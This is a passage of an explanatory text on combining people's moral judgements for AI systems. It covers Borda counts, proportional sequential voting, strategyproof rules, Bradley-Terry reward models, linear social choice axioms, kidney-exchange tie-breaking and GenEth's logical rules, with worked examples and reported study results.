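For each donation, every model ranks all the eligible recipients, and a Borda count combines the rankings. This takes about five seconds, which is fast enough for a charity but would be far too slow for a car about to crash. A dispatcher then sees the top twelve recipients and how each group ranked them, and makes the final choice.

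Participants said that involving several groups made the algorithm fairer, and some called the Borda count democratic. But seven asked to see each group's first choice, because the top twelve often included none of them. The Borda count tends to have this effect because an option that everyone ranks fairly high can collect more points than one that a single group ranks first. Openness also lowered one volunteer's trust in the charity, by revealing how little weight its employees gave to poverty and access to food.

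Lee and colleagues tested the system on 1,760 donations that the charity had already placed in 2018. They measured inequality with the Gini index, which is 0 when every organisation gets the same number of donations and 100 when one organisation gets them all. The index was 68 for the dispatchers' decisions and 42 for the algorithm's. Under the algorithm, the half of the organisations that received least got about 20% of the donations instead of 5%. The typical recipient was in a poorer area, yet the median distance fell from 6.15 miles to 5.5.

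These are good results, but they come from a simulation in which recipients couldn't turn down donations and volunteers couldn't refuse to drive. The dispatchers were also easy to beat, because they tended to choose organisations they remembered from recent donations. Choosing recipients at random gave a Gini index of 32, so merely considering the whole list makes the distribution much more equal. The test shows that a virtual democracy can do the dispatchers' job, but not that voting does it better than averaging the 23 weight vectors would.

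### Errors in the learned rankings

In a virtual democracy, models predict the ballots instead of voters filling them in, and the charity's fitted models got about one comparison in six wrong. Kahng, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Statistical Foundations of Virtual Democracy*, looked for voting rules that are likely to give the same result with predicted rankings as with people's true rankings. They proved that the Borda count is robust in this sense and that pairwise majority consistent rules are not. A rule is pairwise majority consistent if, whenever some ranking agrees with the majority on every pair of options, the rule returns that ranking.

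The Mallows model is a standard way to describe errors in rankings. It starts from a person's true ranking and makes other rankings less likely the more pairs they put in the wrong order. If each extra reversed pair halves the probability, a predicted ranking puts two neighbouring options in the right order two-thirds of the time, and the first and last options in a list of four in the right order 84% of the time. Most errors therefore concern options that the person ranks close together.

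To see how this affects a vote, suppose a charity has models of 100 people, who disagree about four pantries:

| People | True ranking, best first |
|---|---|
| 55 | North, South, East, West |
| 45 | South, East, West, North |

Of 100 people, 55 prefer North to South. They rank South directly below North, so a third of their models will reverse the two. The other 45 people rank South first and North last, so only 16% of their models will reverse them. On average, the models will give North 44 votes and South 56. Adding more people with the same rankings would only make the wrong result more certain.

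| | True rankings | Predicted rankings, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Votes for North against South | 55 to 45 | 44 to 56 |
| Borda points for South | 245 | 199 |
| Borda points for North | 165 | 158 |
| Borda points for East | 145 | 147 |
| Borda points for West | 45 | 96 |

The errors bring the Borda scores closer together but leave the four pantries in the same order. A majority vote counts narrow and wide preferences equally, although errors reverse narrow ones much more often. The Borda count gives less weight to the preferences most likely to be wrong, because adjacent options on a ballot differ by only one point.

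This robustness was one of the reasons Lee and colleagues chose the Borda count for the food charity. However, robustness means only that prediction errors rarely change the result, not that the result is right. A rule that ignored the ballots and always elected North would be more robust than either voting rule. In the example, the Borda count elects South even when every model is perfect, and anyone who thinks the majority should decide will object.

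The errors in this example also vary at random from person to person. But if the designer leaves out a feature that everybody cares about, or fits the models in a way that pulls unusual people towards the average, many models will be wrong in the same direction, and no voting rule can correct that.

### Sharing decisions over time

Even with perfect predictions, a majority vote can leave a permanent minority with no say. If 51% of the voters agree on every case, they win every decision. In *Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making*, Chandak, Goel and Peters (2024) studied rules that share decisions among groups of voters over time. Each voter approves one or more options in each round, and a group with 30% of the voters should get its way in about 30% of the rounds.

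One of these rules, Sequential Phragmén, adapts a method that the Swedish mathematician Edvard Phragmén proposed in the 1890s. Each decision adds one unit of load, which the people who approved it share. In each round, the rule picks the option whose supporters would end up with the lowest average load, including load from earlier rounds.

Suppose 7 people always want one kind of decision and 3 always want another. The majority wins the first two rounds, which gives it 2/7, or 0.29, wins per member. A third win would raise this to 0.43, while a first win for the minority would give it only 0.33 wins per member, so the minority wins the third round. After ten rounds, the majority has won seven and the minority three.

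What a group deserves is harder to define when its members agree only partly. In an example from Chandak and colleagues, two of four voters approve option a in all eight rounds, but one of them also approves b and the other also approves c. Because they are half of the electorate, they have a claim to four decisions. Choosing b twice and c twice would please at least one of them in four rounds, but each would be satisfied only twice. A stronger rule requires at least one member of the group to approve four of the decisions.

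Sequential Phragmén guarantees only the weaker version. The stronger version requires more information about the future. The Method of Equal Shares guarantees it for groups that agree in every round, but requires the number of rounds in advance. Proportional Approval Voting also guarantees it for groups that agree in only some rounds, but requires every vote before the first decision. A hospital doesn't know who will need an organ next month, so it could not use Proportional Approval Voting.

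Chandak and colleagues tested their rules on the Moral Machine data. They trained a separate model for each country, generated new dilemmas and had each model vote for the option it ranked highest. For comparison, they trained a single model on an equal number of answers from every country and used its top choices. Voting with the proportional rules spread satisfaction more evenly, except when the countries' preferences were very similar.

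The researchers describe this as preliminary evidence. The comparison changes two things at once, replacing one model with many and adding a proportional rule. Only the country models vote, and satisfaction means agreement with them, so the result shows nothing about Moral Machine visitors who disagree with most people in their country.

Taking turns also means treating similar cases differently. Suppose two patients like A and B arrive every week. In the first two weeks, the hospital might choose the one who has waited longer, and in the third, the one with more life to gain, because it is then the minority's turn. A food pantry that loses one delivery can receive the next, so taking turns may be fair to pantries as well as to voters. But a patient who needs a kidney may not get another chance, and it would be hard to explain that the outcome depended on who had won the previous votes.

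### Rules that give nobody a reason to lie

Rules that keep track of past wins can reward dishonesty. Under Sequential Phragmén, if a person hides their support for an option that will win anyway, the rule doesn't count the win as theirs, so they have more influence later. The Borda count can reward dishonesty within a single case. When patients C and D joined the waiting list, A won by 7 points to B's 6. If Ben pretends that only waiting time matters, his model ranks D above A, and A's total drops to 6, tying with B. If Cal does the same, B wins.

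A rule is strategyproof if nobody can gain by misreporting their preferences. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (August 2026) gives a way to find such rules when people's preferences are weighted sums and each case has two options. Wojtowicz and colleagues describe a decision rule by what it delivers on average, which they call its impact vector. For each case, they subtract one half from the rule's chance of choosing the first option and multiply the result by the difference between the two options' features. They then average these products over all the cases the rule will face.

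Suppose the hospital sees only cases like A against B, where A is ahead by one decade of life and behind by three years of waiting. A rule that always chooses A has this impact vector:

½ × (1, −3) = (0.5, −1.5)

Compared with tossing a coin, the rule delivers half a decade more life but passes over 1.5 more years of waiting. We calculate each person's gain by multiplying these two differences by the person's weights and adding the results. Ana gains 6 × 0.5 − 1 × 1.5 = 1.5, while Ben and Cal each lose 0.5. Wojtowicz and colleagues call this gain welfare, although it measures how well the decisions match a person's judgements, not how well off the person is.

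With many cases, the possible impact vectors fill a shape with flat faces. Each person's welfare is a weighted sum of the same few coordinates, so finding the best rule is a standard optimisation problem. The rule with the highest total welfare is at the corner furthest in the direction of the averaged weights.

One family of strategyproof rules settles each case by a separate vote. The rule for a case can be a majority vote, a weighted vote or a lottery, as long as voting for an option never makes it less likely to win. These rules are strategyproof because a person's welfare is a sum over cases, and they can influence each case only through their vote on it. Voting for the option they prefer is best in every case, so it is also best for the sum. Exaggerating a preference, which let a majority control the average of the weight vectors, has no effect here because a vote records only which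 option a person prefers.

But the proof does not apply to someone like Dana, who cares how evenly the food bank shares its deliveries. Her satisfaction isn't a sum over separate cases, so she might do better by voting against her preference on Monday.

Random dictatorship belongs to this family. The program draws one person at random and does what that person's model recommends. Lying can't help, because a person's report matters only if the program draws them, and in that case they want it to be accurate. Allan Gibbard proved in 1977 that if people may have any preferences over the outcomes, only lotteries of this kind are both strategyproof and certain to follow a unanimous choice. Requiring preferences to be weighted sums excludes enough of them that other rules also have both properties, including the majority vote on each case.

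The designer can get this result without storing all the models. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that a single weight vector, used to choose options with logistic probabilities, can give each person the same expected welfare as the lottery, or as close to it as the designer likes. The match holds on average but not case by case.

### Limits on how much anyone can lose

The same framework lets a designer guarantee each person a minimum level of welfare. Suppose half of the hospital's cases are like A against B. In the other half, one patient would gain a decade more of life than the other, who has waited only 1.5 years longer, so Ana, Ben and Cal all prefer the patient with more life to gain. The rule with the highest total welfare always chooses that patient. Ben loses 0.5 on the first kind of case and gains 0.25 on the second, so he is worse off than if the hospital tossed a coin every time.

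To prevent this, the designer can require that nobody end up worse off than with coin tosses. The best rule then chooses A in only 75% of the first kind of case. Ben's loss there falls to 0.25, and his gain on the second kind cancels it out. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that a minimum like this always has the same effect as giving extra weight to the people it protects. In this example, multiplying Ben's and Cal's weights by 1.5 makes their combined margin for B equal to Ana's margin for A. The rule can then choose either patient without changing the weighted total.

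Floors can make lying worthwhile again. If Ben claims that a decade of life is worth 1.6 years of waiting instead of 2, he appears to gain less from the second kind of case. To keep him above the floor, the hospital can then choose A in only about 54% of the first kind of case, which is what Ben wanted.

Wojtowicz and colleagues tested floors on a set of preferences between language models' answers, with a separate model for each of 2,387 people. The rule with the highest total welfare, ordinary pooled training and random dictatorship each left some people worse off than coin tosses would have. Floors protected these people, but average welfare fell as the floors rose. Most of this loss came from a small number of people with unusual preferences, and removing any one of them from the data would have benefited everyone else. Adopting floors therefore means letting a few dissenters change the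 outcome for thousands of people.

### The price of a random dictator

Wojtowicz and colleagues also measured how much less total welfare random dictatorship produces than the rule with the highest total. The table includes two other results from their paper: how often a weighted sum predicted a person's choices on comparisons that weren't used to fit it, and the majority margin, which is the average gap across cases between the shares of people who favour each option.

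| Data | Correct predictions | Majority margin | Welfare lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kidney allocation | 87.8% | 0.66 | 15.7% |
| Language-model answers | 74.5% | 0.60 | 26.0% |
| Food donation | 79.5% | 0.52 | 31.0% |
| Crash dilemmas | 60.1% | 0.41 | 41.8% |

The lottery loses more welfare when people disagree more. A margin of 0.66 corresponds to a typical split of 83% to 17%, and a margin of 0.41 to about 70% to 30%. The figure for crash dilemmas may be too high, though, because models that predict only 60% of a person's choices are noisy, and noise makes people look more divided than they are. All four losses also depend on adding up fitted weights, whose size partly reflects how consistently each person answered. The lottery did spread welfare more evenly than the other rules when the models' choices were close to deterministic.

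In theory, the loss can be much worse. Suppose 99 people prefer patient B by a margin of 0.01 and one person prefers patient A by 10. The total favours A by 10 to 0.99, but the lottery chooses B 99% of the time. A majority vote would do no better, since it would always choose B. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that there is no limit to the share of achievable welfare that a random dictatorship can lose this way, although they found no pattern this extreme in their four datasets.

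The lottery also never selects a compromise that nobody ranks first. In the earlier example with two opposed camps, it would choose patient M 55% of the time and N 45% of the time, but never V, who was everybody's second choice and had the highest total score.

Majority voting does protect patients from principles that few people hold. If one person in a hundred would turn down any patient with a criminal record, a majority vote will usually overrule that person's model. Under random dictatorship, that model decides about one case in a hundred, or dozens of cases in a system that allocates thousands of organs. The designer could forbid such principles in advance, but would then be deciding which moral views may enter the draw.

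The program can draw one person for the whole system or draw again for each case. Everyone's expected welfare is the same either way, but a single draw could leave every patient subject to one person's principles for years, while drawing for each case spreads the decisions among many people and may treat identical patients differently on the same day.

People sometimes defend lotteries in medicine because they treat patients with equal claims as equals. That argument only supports drawing lots between patients whose claims are equal, whereas random dictatorship draws lots between the judges. If 99 out of 100 judges think patient A has the stronger claim, patient B still has a 1% chance of getting the organ. This is fair to the one judge who disagrees, but if the other 99 are right, patient A risks losing the organ to someone with a weaker claim.

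## Fitting one model to everyone's pooled judgements

Averaging and virtual democracy both start by modelling each person separately, which takes dozens of answers per person. A designer who has only a few answers from each person can instead pool all the comparisons and fit a single scoring model to them, as developers of language models usually do. When people disagree, the choice of fitting method determines whose preferences prevail.

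### Scores for eight types of kidney patient

Some patients who need a kidney have a friend or relative who is willing to donate but medically incompatible. In a kidney exchange, these pairs swap donors, and an algorithm looks for the set of swaps that gives the most patients a transplant. Often several sets give the same number of transplants. Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues used people's moral judgements to break such ties in *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values* (2020).

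The researchers first asked 100 people which facts about patients an allocation policy should consider. The most common suggestions were age, behaviour that affects health, and general health. The researchers gave each fact two values. A patient was 30 or 70 years old, had drunk alcohol once a month or five times a day before the diagnosis, and had either no other major health problem or skin cancer in remission. Another 289 people then judged all 28 pairs of the resulting eight types of patient, and the researchers fitted one Bradley-Terry model to the 8,092 answers.

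In their version of the model, the ratio of two patient types' scores equals the odds of choosing the first type over the second. The top type, a healthy 30-year-old who rarely drank, scored 1. An otherwise identical patient with a history of heavy drinking scored 0.103, so the model predicts that about 91% of people would choose the light drinker.

If 90% of people choose one type of patient over another, the odds are 9 to 1, so the score is nine times as high. But this doesn't make the patient nine times as valuable. Nearly everyone would choose the light drinker whether they thought that patient's claim was slightly stronger or a thousand times stronger. An algorithm that maximised the total score would save one light drinker instead of nine heavy drinkers, whose scores add up to only 0.93. The survey didn't include such a choice, so Freedman and colleagues used the scores only to choose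 between solutions with the maximum number of transplants.

They tested this rule in simulations covering five years. About 62% of patients found a match, the same as without the scores, but patients of the top type found one nearly twice as often as those of the bottom type. Almost all of the effect was among pairs whose blood types made them hard to match. The results barely changed when the researchers replaced the scores with evenly spaced numbers in the same order, so the order of the types mattered much more for breaking ties than the size of the scores.

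The order still doesn't reflect how much people disagree. *Aligning with Heterogeneous Preferences for Kidney Exchange* (2020) points out that an algorithm of this kind will always save a patient of the higher-scoring type. The preference of the 9% who would choose the heavy drinker therefore never decides a tie between the two patients.

### Why pooling is different from averaging

Suppose Ana, Ben and Cal each judge patients A and B many times, and a program pools their answers without recording who gave which. Ana chooses A 95% of the time, and Ben and Cal each choose A 27% of the time. A wins 49.7% of the pooled comparisons, so the program scores B about 0.01 higher than A. If it instead scored the patients separately for each person and averaged the results, A would be ahead by 0.33.

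The two methods differ because Bradley-Terry probabilities level off as the margin grows. Ana's margin of 3 puts her chance of choosing A 45 percentage points above 50%. Ben's and Cal's margins of 1 each put their chances 23 points below 50%, for a total of 46. Ana can never add more than 50 points, so with one more person like Ben, B would win however large Ana's margin was.

This limit has an advantage. In pooled data, a person who answers very consistently counts for at most one full vote on each comparison, so they can't dominate the result as they can when designers average raw weights. If everyone answers without error, pooling their judgements of two options gives the same result as a majority vote.

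### Reward models and the Borda count

To train a language model on human preferences, developers show people two answers to the same prompt and ask which is better. They then train a reward model, usually a neural network, to score answers so that the ones people chose tend to score higher. This training uses the Bradley-Terry formula and treats all comparisons as if they came from one person. Finally, they train the language model to give answers with high scores without straying too far from its original behaviour.

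Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, studied reward models fitted to answers that depend on information the model isn't given, such as who is answering. They proved that, under certain conditions, the fitted scores rank the options by Borda count. An option's Borda count here is its average probability of beating another option, which gives the same order as counting points on ballots.

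In the earlier example, a camp of 55% counts only decades of life gained, and the other 45% count only years waited. Patient M had 4 decades to gain and 1 year of waiting, V had 3 and 3, and N had 1 and 4. If people answer without error, 55% prefer M to V, 55% prefer V to N and 55% prefer M to N. No Bradley-Terry scores can produce all three percentages, because equal percentages require equal gaps between scores, and the gap between M and N is the sum of the other two. The best fit gives M a score of 0.13, V a score of 0 and N a score of −0.13. The model then predicts that M will beat V 53% of the time and N 57% of the time. Both predictions are wrong, but they average 55%, which is how often M wins.

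The best fit always produces this match. If an option's average predicted chance of winning were lower than its actual average, raising its score would improve the fit. An option with a higher score has a higher predicted chance against any given rival, so it must have a higher actual average. Pooling therefore puts M first, while averaging the two camps' weights puts V first.

The proof assumes unlimited data, pairs drawn uniformly at random, and a model that can give each option any score. It also assumes a small penalty on large scores, which guarantees that a best fit exists. Halpern and colleagues give a more general version in which some options appear in comparisons more often than others. In that version, an option's Borda count is its chance of beating an option drawn with those unequal frequencies.

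Siththaranjan and colleagues also show that the Borda count converts each person's score for an option into a percentile among all the options and averages the percentiles. Pooling therefore puts everyone on a common scale, whereas designers who average weights have to choose one themselves. But the scale depends on which options are compared, and it compresses extreme scores.

That compression can hurt a minority with a lot at stake. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on applying to college. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. The reward model learns to give low scores to answers about the grant. This saves most users a little time but may leave poorer students without information they need to afford college. Mentioning the grant has a higher average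 benefit, but the comparisons don't show how much it matters to each user.

The pooled ranking matches the ranking by average score if people's deviations from the average are independent and follow the same distribution for every option. The Pell Grant doesn't meet this condition because users disagree about it much more than about most topics. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the ranking by average score from pooled comparisons alone, even with unlimited data.

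Random errors in people's answers can make the loss smaller. *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting* (Alipour and Goyal, 2026) assumes that everyone's scores lie between 0 and 1 and that rankings follow the Plackett-Luce model, with a parameter β ≥ 1 that is larger when people make fewer errors. With enough voters, the best option's average score is at most β(1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β)) times that of the Borda winner. This limit is 2.2 when β is 1 and 5.1 when β is 5, no matter how many options there are. If people make no errors, there is no such limit. Errors help because people who barely care split their answers almost evenly, so the size of a majority partly reflects how strongly people feel.

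Training the language model can magnify a small majority. In Halpern and colleagues' formula for idealised training, training multiplies the odds of one answer over another by e^(β × reward gap), where β now measures how hard the developers push for high rewards. If 55% of people prefer one of two answers, the reward gap is 0.20. With β at 20, a model that gave both answers equally often before training would then give the preferred one 98% of the time.

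### How a pooled weighted sum can overrule everyone

Real reward models calculate scores from features, so they can't give every answer the score that fits best. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* tests two requirements for linear social choice, where the combined rule must itself be a weighted sum of features. Pareto optimality, which is Arrow's condition, requires the rule to follow unanimous preferences. Pairwise majority consistency requires the rule to agree with the majority on every pair whenever some weighted sum does.

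The Bradley-Terry fit can violate both, as can any other fit that minimises a convex loss, apart from degenerate cases. A loss is a penalty for scoring a pair in the wrong order, and it is convex if its slope never decreases as the error grows. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* notes that the published proof contains a wrong value but that the theorem holds once the value is corrected.

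A small change to our two camps shows the problem. Suppose each camp also cares slightly about the other feature, giving the majority weights of (4, 0.4) and the minority weights of (0.4, 4). Everybody now agrees that a longer wait strengthens a patient's claim. We also add a patient V2, who is like V but has waited one week longer. The majority ranks the patients M, V2, V, N, and the minority N, V2, V, M.

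The Bradley-Terry weights that best fit these rankings are about (0.060, −0.039). With these weights, waiting lowers a patient's score, although everyone counts it in the patient's favour. V therefore scores higher than V2, which violates Pareto optimality. The result also violates pairwise majority consistency, because the 55% camp's weights would produce a ranking that agrees with the majority on every pair.

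The weight on waiting is negative because of the positions of M, V and N. Moving from M to V loses one decade of life and adds two years of waiting. Moving from V to N loses two decades and adds one year. The camps split 55 to 45 on both steps, so the best fit makes the score fall by about the same amount each time. If only life gained counted, the score would fall twice as far on the second step as on the first. Making waiting count against patients evens out the two falls. The unanimous preference for V2 favours a positive weight, but a one-week difference changes the scores so little that getting that pair wrong barely worsens the fit. If V2 had waited three months longer than V, that preference would have made the weight positive.

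The pair in the data is nearly a tie, but the rule may also be used to decide cases that are not close. If two new patients would gain the same number of years of life, the rule would choose the one who had waited one year over the one who had waited ten, and everyone in both camps would object.

A model that could give each patient any score would not make this mistake, since the Borda count always respects unanimous preferences. But its ranking can change when a near-copy of an option is added. With V2, a near-copy of V, on the list, V2 wins 67% of its comparisons, M 55%, N 45% and V 33%. Adding V2 moves M out of first place and drops V from second place to last. Halpern and colleagues consider this sensitivity a particular problem for language models, which often produce many paraphrases of the same answer. The scores can depend on how many paraphrases happened to be in the sample.

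### Choosing a ranking that respects agreement

One repair is to fit the weights to the majority's choice on each pair instead of to everyone's choices. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* proves that this restores pairwise majority consistency. But it also proves that a rule can't always satisfy Pareto optimality if it uses only the majority's preference on each pair and has to produce a weighted sum.

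The paper therefore proposes a rule that also uses unanimous preferences. The rule fills the ranking from the top, using each option's Copeland score, which is the number of rivals it beats by a majority. For each position, it picks the option with the highest score among those that some weight vector could put there, given the positions already filled and every unanimous preference. Checking whether such a weight vector exists is a routine optimisation problem. The rule satisfies both requirements. It also ranks an option first whenever more than half of the voters do, and a winner stays first if a voter moves it up their ballot.

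For our four patients, the methods give different results:

| Method | Ranking |
|---|---|
| Pooled fit with a weighted sum | M, V, V2, N |
| Pooled fit with any score for each patient | V2, M, N, V |
| Average of everyone's weight vectors | V2, V, M, N |
| Copeland-based rule | M, V2, V, N |

The Copeland-based rule returns exactly what the 55% want, and the other 45% have no influence. Pairwise majority consistency requires this here, so a rule that violates it isn't necessarily flawed. A rule that overrules everyone is much harder to defend. Averaging people's weights never overrules everyone, because an option that scores higher for every person also has a higher average score. The problem therefore comes from fitting the weighted sum to pooled comparisons, not from the weighted sum alone. Pooled comparisons don't contain the individual weight vectors that a designer would need for an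 average.

The Copeland-based rule also assumes that a weighted sum can represent each person's ranking. In the earlier example of three patients who differ only in age, the rule returns nothing if everybody ranks the middle patient first.

*Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* offers a method for such cases. The method adds a separate correction to each option's weighted sum and finds the smallest total correction that satisfies every unanimous preference and every majority preference, after dropping enough majority preferences to break any cycles. The total correction measures how far the group's preferences are from any that a weighted sum could express. If the patients' ages are coded as 0, 1 and 2 and the weight is 1, the middle patient needs a correction of just over 1 to come first.

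A correction for one option is no help in scoring a new one, so Nasipuri and colleagues, who wrote the paper, also developed a version that penalises the weighted sum for each pair it would get wrong by itself. They tested it on data in which groups of five people had each ranked four statements written by a language model. They used 500 questions and applied only the weights, without the corrections:

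| Method | Unanimous preferences reversed | Other majority preferences reversed | All reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry weighted sum | 2.24% | 22.71% | 17.51% |
| Their method | 0.44% | 1.72% | 1.39% |

The first row suggests that reversals of unanimous preferences occur outside specially built examples, though not often. The improvement is large, but the researchers counted reversals on the same comparisons they used to fit the weights. With 768 features for 2,000 statements, the weights could fit those comparisons closely and still reverse unanimous preferences on new questions.

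### Larger models and better-chosen comparisons

The problem can still occur with a more flexible reward model. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) proves this for scores that are polynomials, which may include terms such as life gained multiplied by years waited. The paper's example needs only two features and three voters, but the number of options it needs rises with the polynomial's degree, from 8 for degree 2 to 112 for degree 10. The paper also gives similar counterexamples for neural networks with one hidden layer of any fixed width and limits on the size of the parameters. Real reward models are far larger than these networks, and the proofs show only that failures are possible, not that they are common.

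A more promising approach is to choose the comparisons better. In our example, every pair except V and V2 trades life gained against waiting, so we can learn little from the data about waiting by itself. Hollender and Kraiczy consider an ideal dataset in which the differences between paired options point in every direction equally often and all have the same length. Under suitable assumptions, a weighted sum fitted to such data satisfies Pareto optimality, even for pairs that were not in the data. It can still violate pairwise majority consistency.

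Symmetry helps explain the result. If nobody makes errors and the questions cover all directions evenly, each person's answers pull the Bradley-Terry weights straight towards that person's own weight vector. The pull is equally strong for everyone, because the answers don't depend on the vector's length. The fitted weights therefore point in the same direction as the average of everyone's vectors after scaling them to length 1. Pooling then preserves unanimous preferences, but it gives a strongly opposed minority less than its share of the disputed cases, as Feffer and colleagues found for that average.

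Designers may find it hard to collect such data, because two answers from the same language model are often similar and their differences probably don't cover all directions evenly. They could instead give more weight to rare kinds of comparison, which Hollender and Kraiczy suggest as a topic for further work.

### Principles as voters

Hollender and Kraiczy apply these results to principles as well as people. Some developers ask raters to judge answers by a stated principle, such as helpfulness or harmlessness, and then pool the comparisons, so each principle acts as a voter. Pareto optimality is violated if an answer that is both less helpful and more harmful than another gets a higher reward. They argue that Pareto optimality matters more for principles than for people, because three or four principles often favour the same answer, while a large crowd of raters seldom all do.

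Siththaranjan and colleagues ran an experiment with two such voters. They used a public dataset in which raters had judged half of the comparisons by helpfulness and honesty and the other half by harmlessness. They trained reward models on each half and on both together. Then they tested the models on pairs of answers, one harmful and one safe, to jailbreak prompts, which are designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers.

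| Training data | Harmful answer scores higher | Correctly picks the more helpful answer to harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Both, with cautious scoring | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The combined model prefers the harmful answer in a quarter of the pairs. It has no information about which principle the raters applied to each comparison, so a harmful answer can rank higher if it is very helpful.

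The cautious model in the last row estimates a range of possible scores for each answer rather than a single score. The range is wide when the principles conflict. Siththaranjan and colleagues judged each answer by a score near the bottom of its range, so an answer must do reasonably well on both principles to score well. This resembles maximin, with principles in place of people. Without this caution, the same model scored the harmful answer higher in 32.1% of pairs, which was worse than ordinary training. These percentages describe the reward models' scores, and the researchers did not use the reward models to train a chatbot and see how it would behave.

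### What a few answers per person can reveal

Developers often don't record who made which comparison, so they effectively have one answer per person. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries*, worked out what developers can learn about a whole population from such data. They assume that everyone's preferences are weighted sums, that each weight vector has length 1 and that developers can ask questions in any direction.

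With one comparison per person and enough people, the designer can estimate the population's average weight vector as accurately as needed, and so find the option with the highest average score. This result doesn't contradict the impossibility result of Siththaranjan and colleagues, because the assumption that all vectors have length 1 already determines how much each person counts.

One comparison per person doesn't reveal how people differ from the average. Suppose that in one town, half the people always want a self-driving car to protect its passengers and the other half always want it to protect pedestrians. In another town, half think the car should never swerve and half think it should always swerve. We can ask about two dilemmas:

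| Person's principle | Staying on course kills pedestrians, swerving kills passengers | Staying on course kills passengers, swerving kills pedestrians |
|---|---|---|
| First town: protect passengers | Stay | Swerve |
| First town: protect pedestrians | Swerve | Stay |
| Second town: never swerve | Stay | Stay |
| Second town: always swerve | Swerve | Swerve |

If each person answers only one dilemma, both towns split 50–50 on each, so nobody can tell the towns apart. They can be told apart if each person answers both, because everyone in the first town gives two different answers and everyone in the second gives the same answer twice.

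Ge and colleagues prove that this holds much more generally. Two comparisons per person are enough to identify the entire distribution of weight vectors in the population, although they reveal very little about any one person. A single question is also enough if people respond only when they strongly prefer one option. The results for several comparisons still hold when people make random errors that follow the Bradley-Terry model.

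A designer who knows the distribution can use rules that take disagreement into account. One rule subtracts a penalty from each option's average score in proportion to how much people's scores for it vary. Another chooses a small set of options so that most people like at least one. Both need information that one comparison per person can't provide. A developer whose raters each answer hundreds of questions already has this information, but loses it by not recording which answers came from the same person. An anonymous code for each rater would be enough to keep it.

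## Learning and combining principles written as rules or sentences

A weight vector records how much a feature counts, but not why or under what conditions. As the kidney interviews showed, two people can give waiting time the same weight, one because of urgency and the other because of fairness. A program that recorded their principles as sentences could distinguish those reasons.

Sentences can also contain conditions, such as counting dependents only if they are young, and prohibitions, such as never considering a criminal record. Researchers have tried to learn explicit principles from people's judgements both as logical rules, which a computer applies exactly, and as ordinary sentences, which a language model has to interpret.

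### Logical rules from ethicists' verdicts

*GenEth* (Anderson and Anderson, 2014) describes a program that works out a rule through dialogue with ethicists. The ethicists start with a dilemma that has two possible actions. In the paper's main example, a driver is speeding, drifting out of lane or about to hit something, and the car's software can either take control or leave the driver in charge.

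The ethicists then enter cases. For each one, they name the relevant features, state which action is right, and give both actions a whole number for each feature. A positive number means that the action satisfies a duty, such as respecting the driver's autonomy, and a negative number means that it violates the duty. The program subtracts the wrong action's numbers from the right action's:

| Case | Right action | Avoiding collisions | Staying in lane | Driver's autonomy | Speed limit | Preventing harm to people |
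|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The driver moves into a clear lane to avoid an object | Leave the driver in charge | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 2. The driver drifts in and out of lane with nothing ahead | Take control | 0 | 2 | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3. The driver is speeding to get a passenger to hospital | Leave the driver in charge | 0 | 0 | 2 | −2 | 2 |
| 4. The driver brakes for a bale of hay with another vehicle close behind | Take control | 1 | 0 | −2 | 0 | 4 |

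GenEth learns from these differences by inductive logic programming, a method that searches for a logical rule covering all the positive examples and none of the negative ones. Every case provides one positive and one negative example, because if the first action is preferable to the second, the second is not preferable to the first. The program starts with a rule under which every action is preferable to every other. It then raises the minimum difference that the rule requires on each duty until the rule covers no negative examples. If the rule no longer covers a positive example, the program adds an alternative clause that does.

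After the first case, the rule is that an action is preferable unless it trails by 2 on autonomy. The second case contradicts this, because the right action there does trail by 2, so the program adds a clause about staying in lane. After all four cases, an action is preferable if it meets at least one of these conditions:

- It is ahead by at least 1 on staying in lane.
- It is ahead by at least 1 on avoiding collisions.
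- It trails by no more than 1 on staying in lane, no more than 1 on autonomy and no more than 3 on preventing harm to people.

A designer can trace each clause to the cases that made it necessary and use those cases to justify a decision. The program also detects contradictions. If two cases have identical numbers but opposite verdicts, the ethicists must have left out a feature or used too coarse a scale. They had to widen the scale for two of the duties to describe the case involving the bale of hay.

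But a rule that fits every case so far can fail badly on the next one. In Anderson and Anderson's sixth case, a person is standing in front of the car and the driver has not begun to brake. The ethicists want the software to take control, but the rule learned from the first four cases would leave the driver in charge, because that action scores higher on autonomy and only 2 lower on preventing harm. The rule also gives the wrong answer in the fifth case, where the driver is greatly exceeding the speed limit for no good reason. The program can correct both errors, but only after someone thinks of those cases and adds them.

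These examples don't show that logical rules are better than weights, either, because a weighted sum can fit all six cases, for instance with weights of 1 for autonomy, 2 for staying in lane, 0.6 for the speed limit, 1.5 for preventing harm and 1 for avoiding collisions. A test covering several kinds of dilemma gives stronger evidence that GenEth's rules are reasonable. Ethicists agreed with the program's answers to 123 of 140 questions.

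### When the ethicists disagree

GenEth doesn't combine conflicting principles, because it needs one agreed verdict for each case. Anderson and Anderson think that machines should not make decisions where ethicists disagree about what is right. Hooker and Kim (2018) reply in *Toward Non-Intuition-Based Machine Ethics* that a machine may be unable to abstain, since not choosing is also a choice. For example, if a car's software does nothing until ethicists agree, the decision is left to the driver.

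Hooker and Kim also question why the ethicists' intuitions should be the standard. They cite evidence that professional ethicists' intuitions are no better than other people's, but acknowledge that it comes from a review that mostly compares ethicists' beliefs with their behavior.

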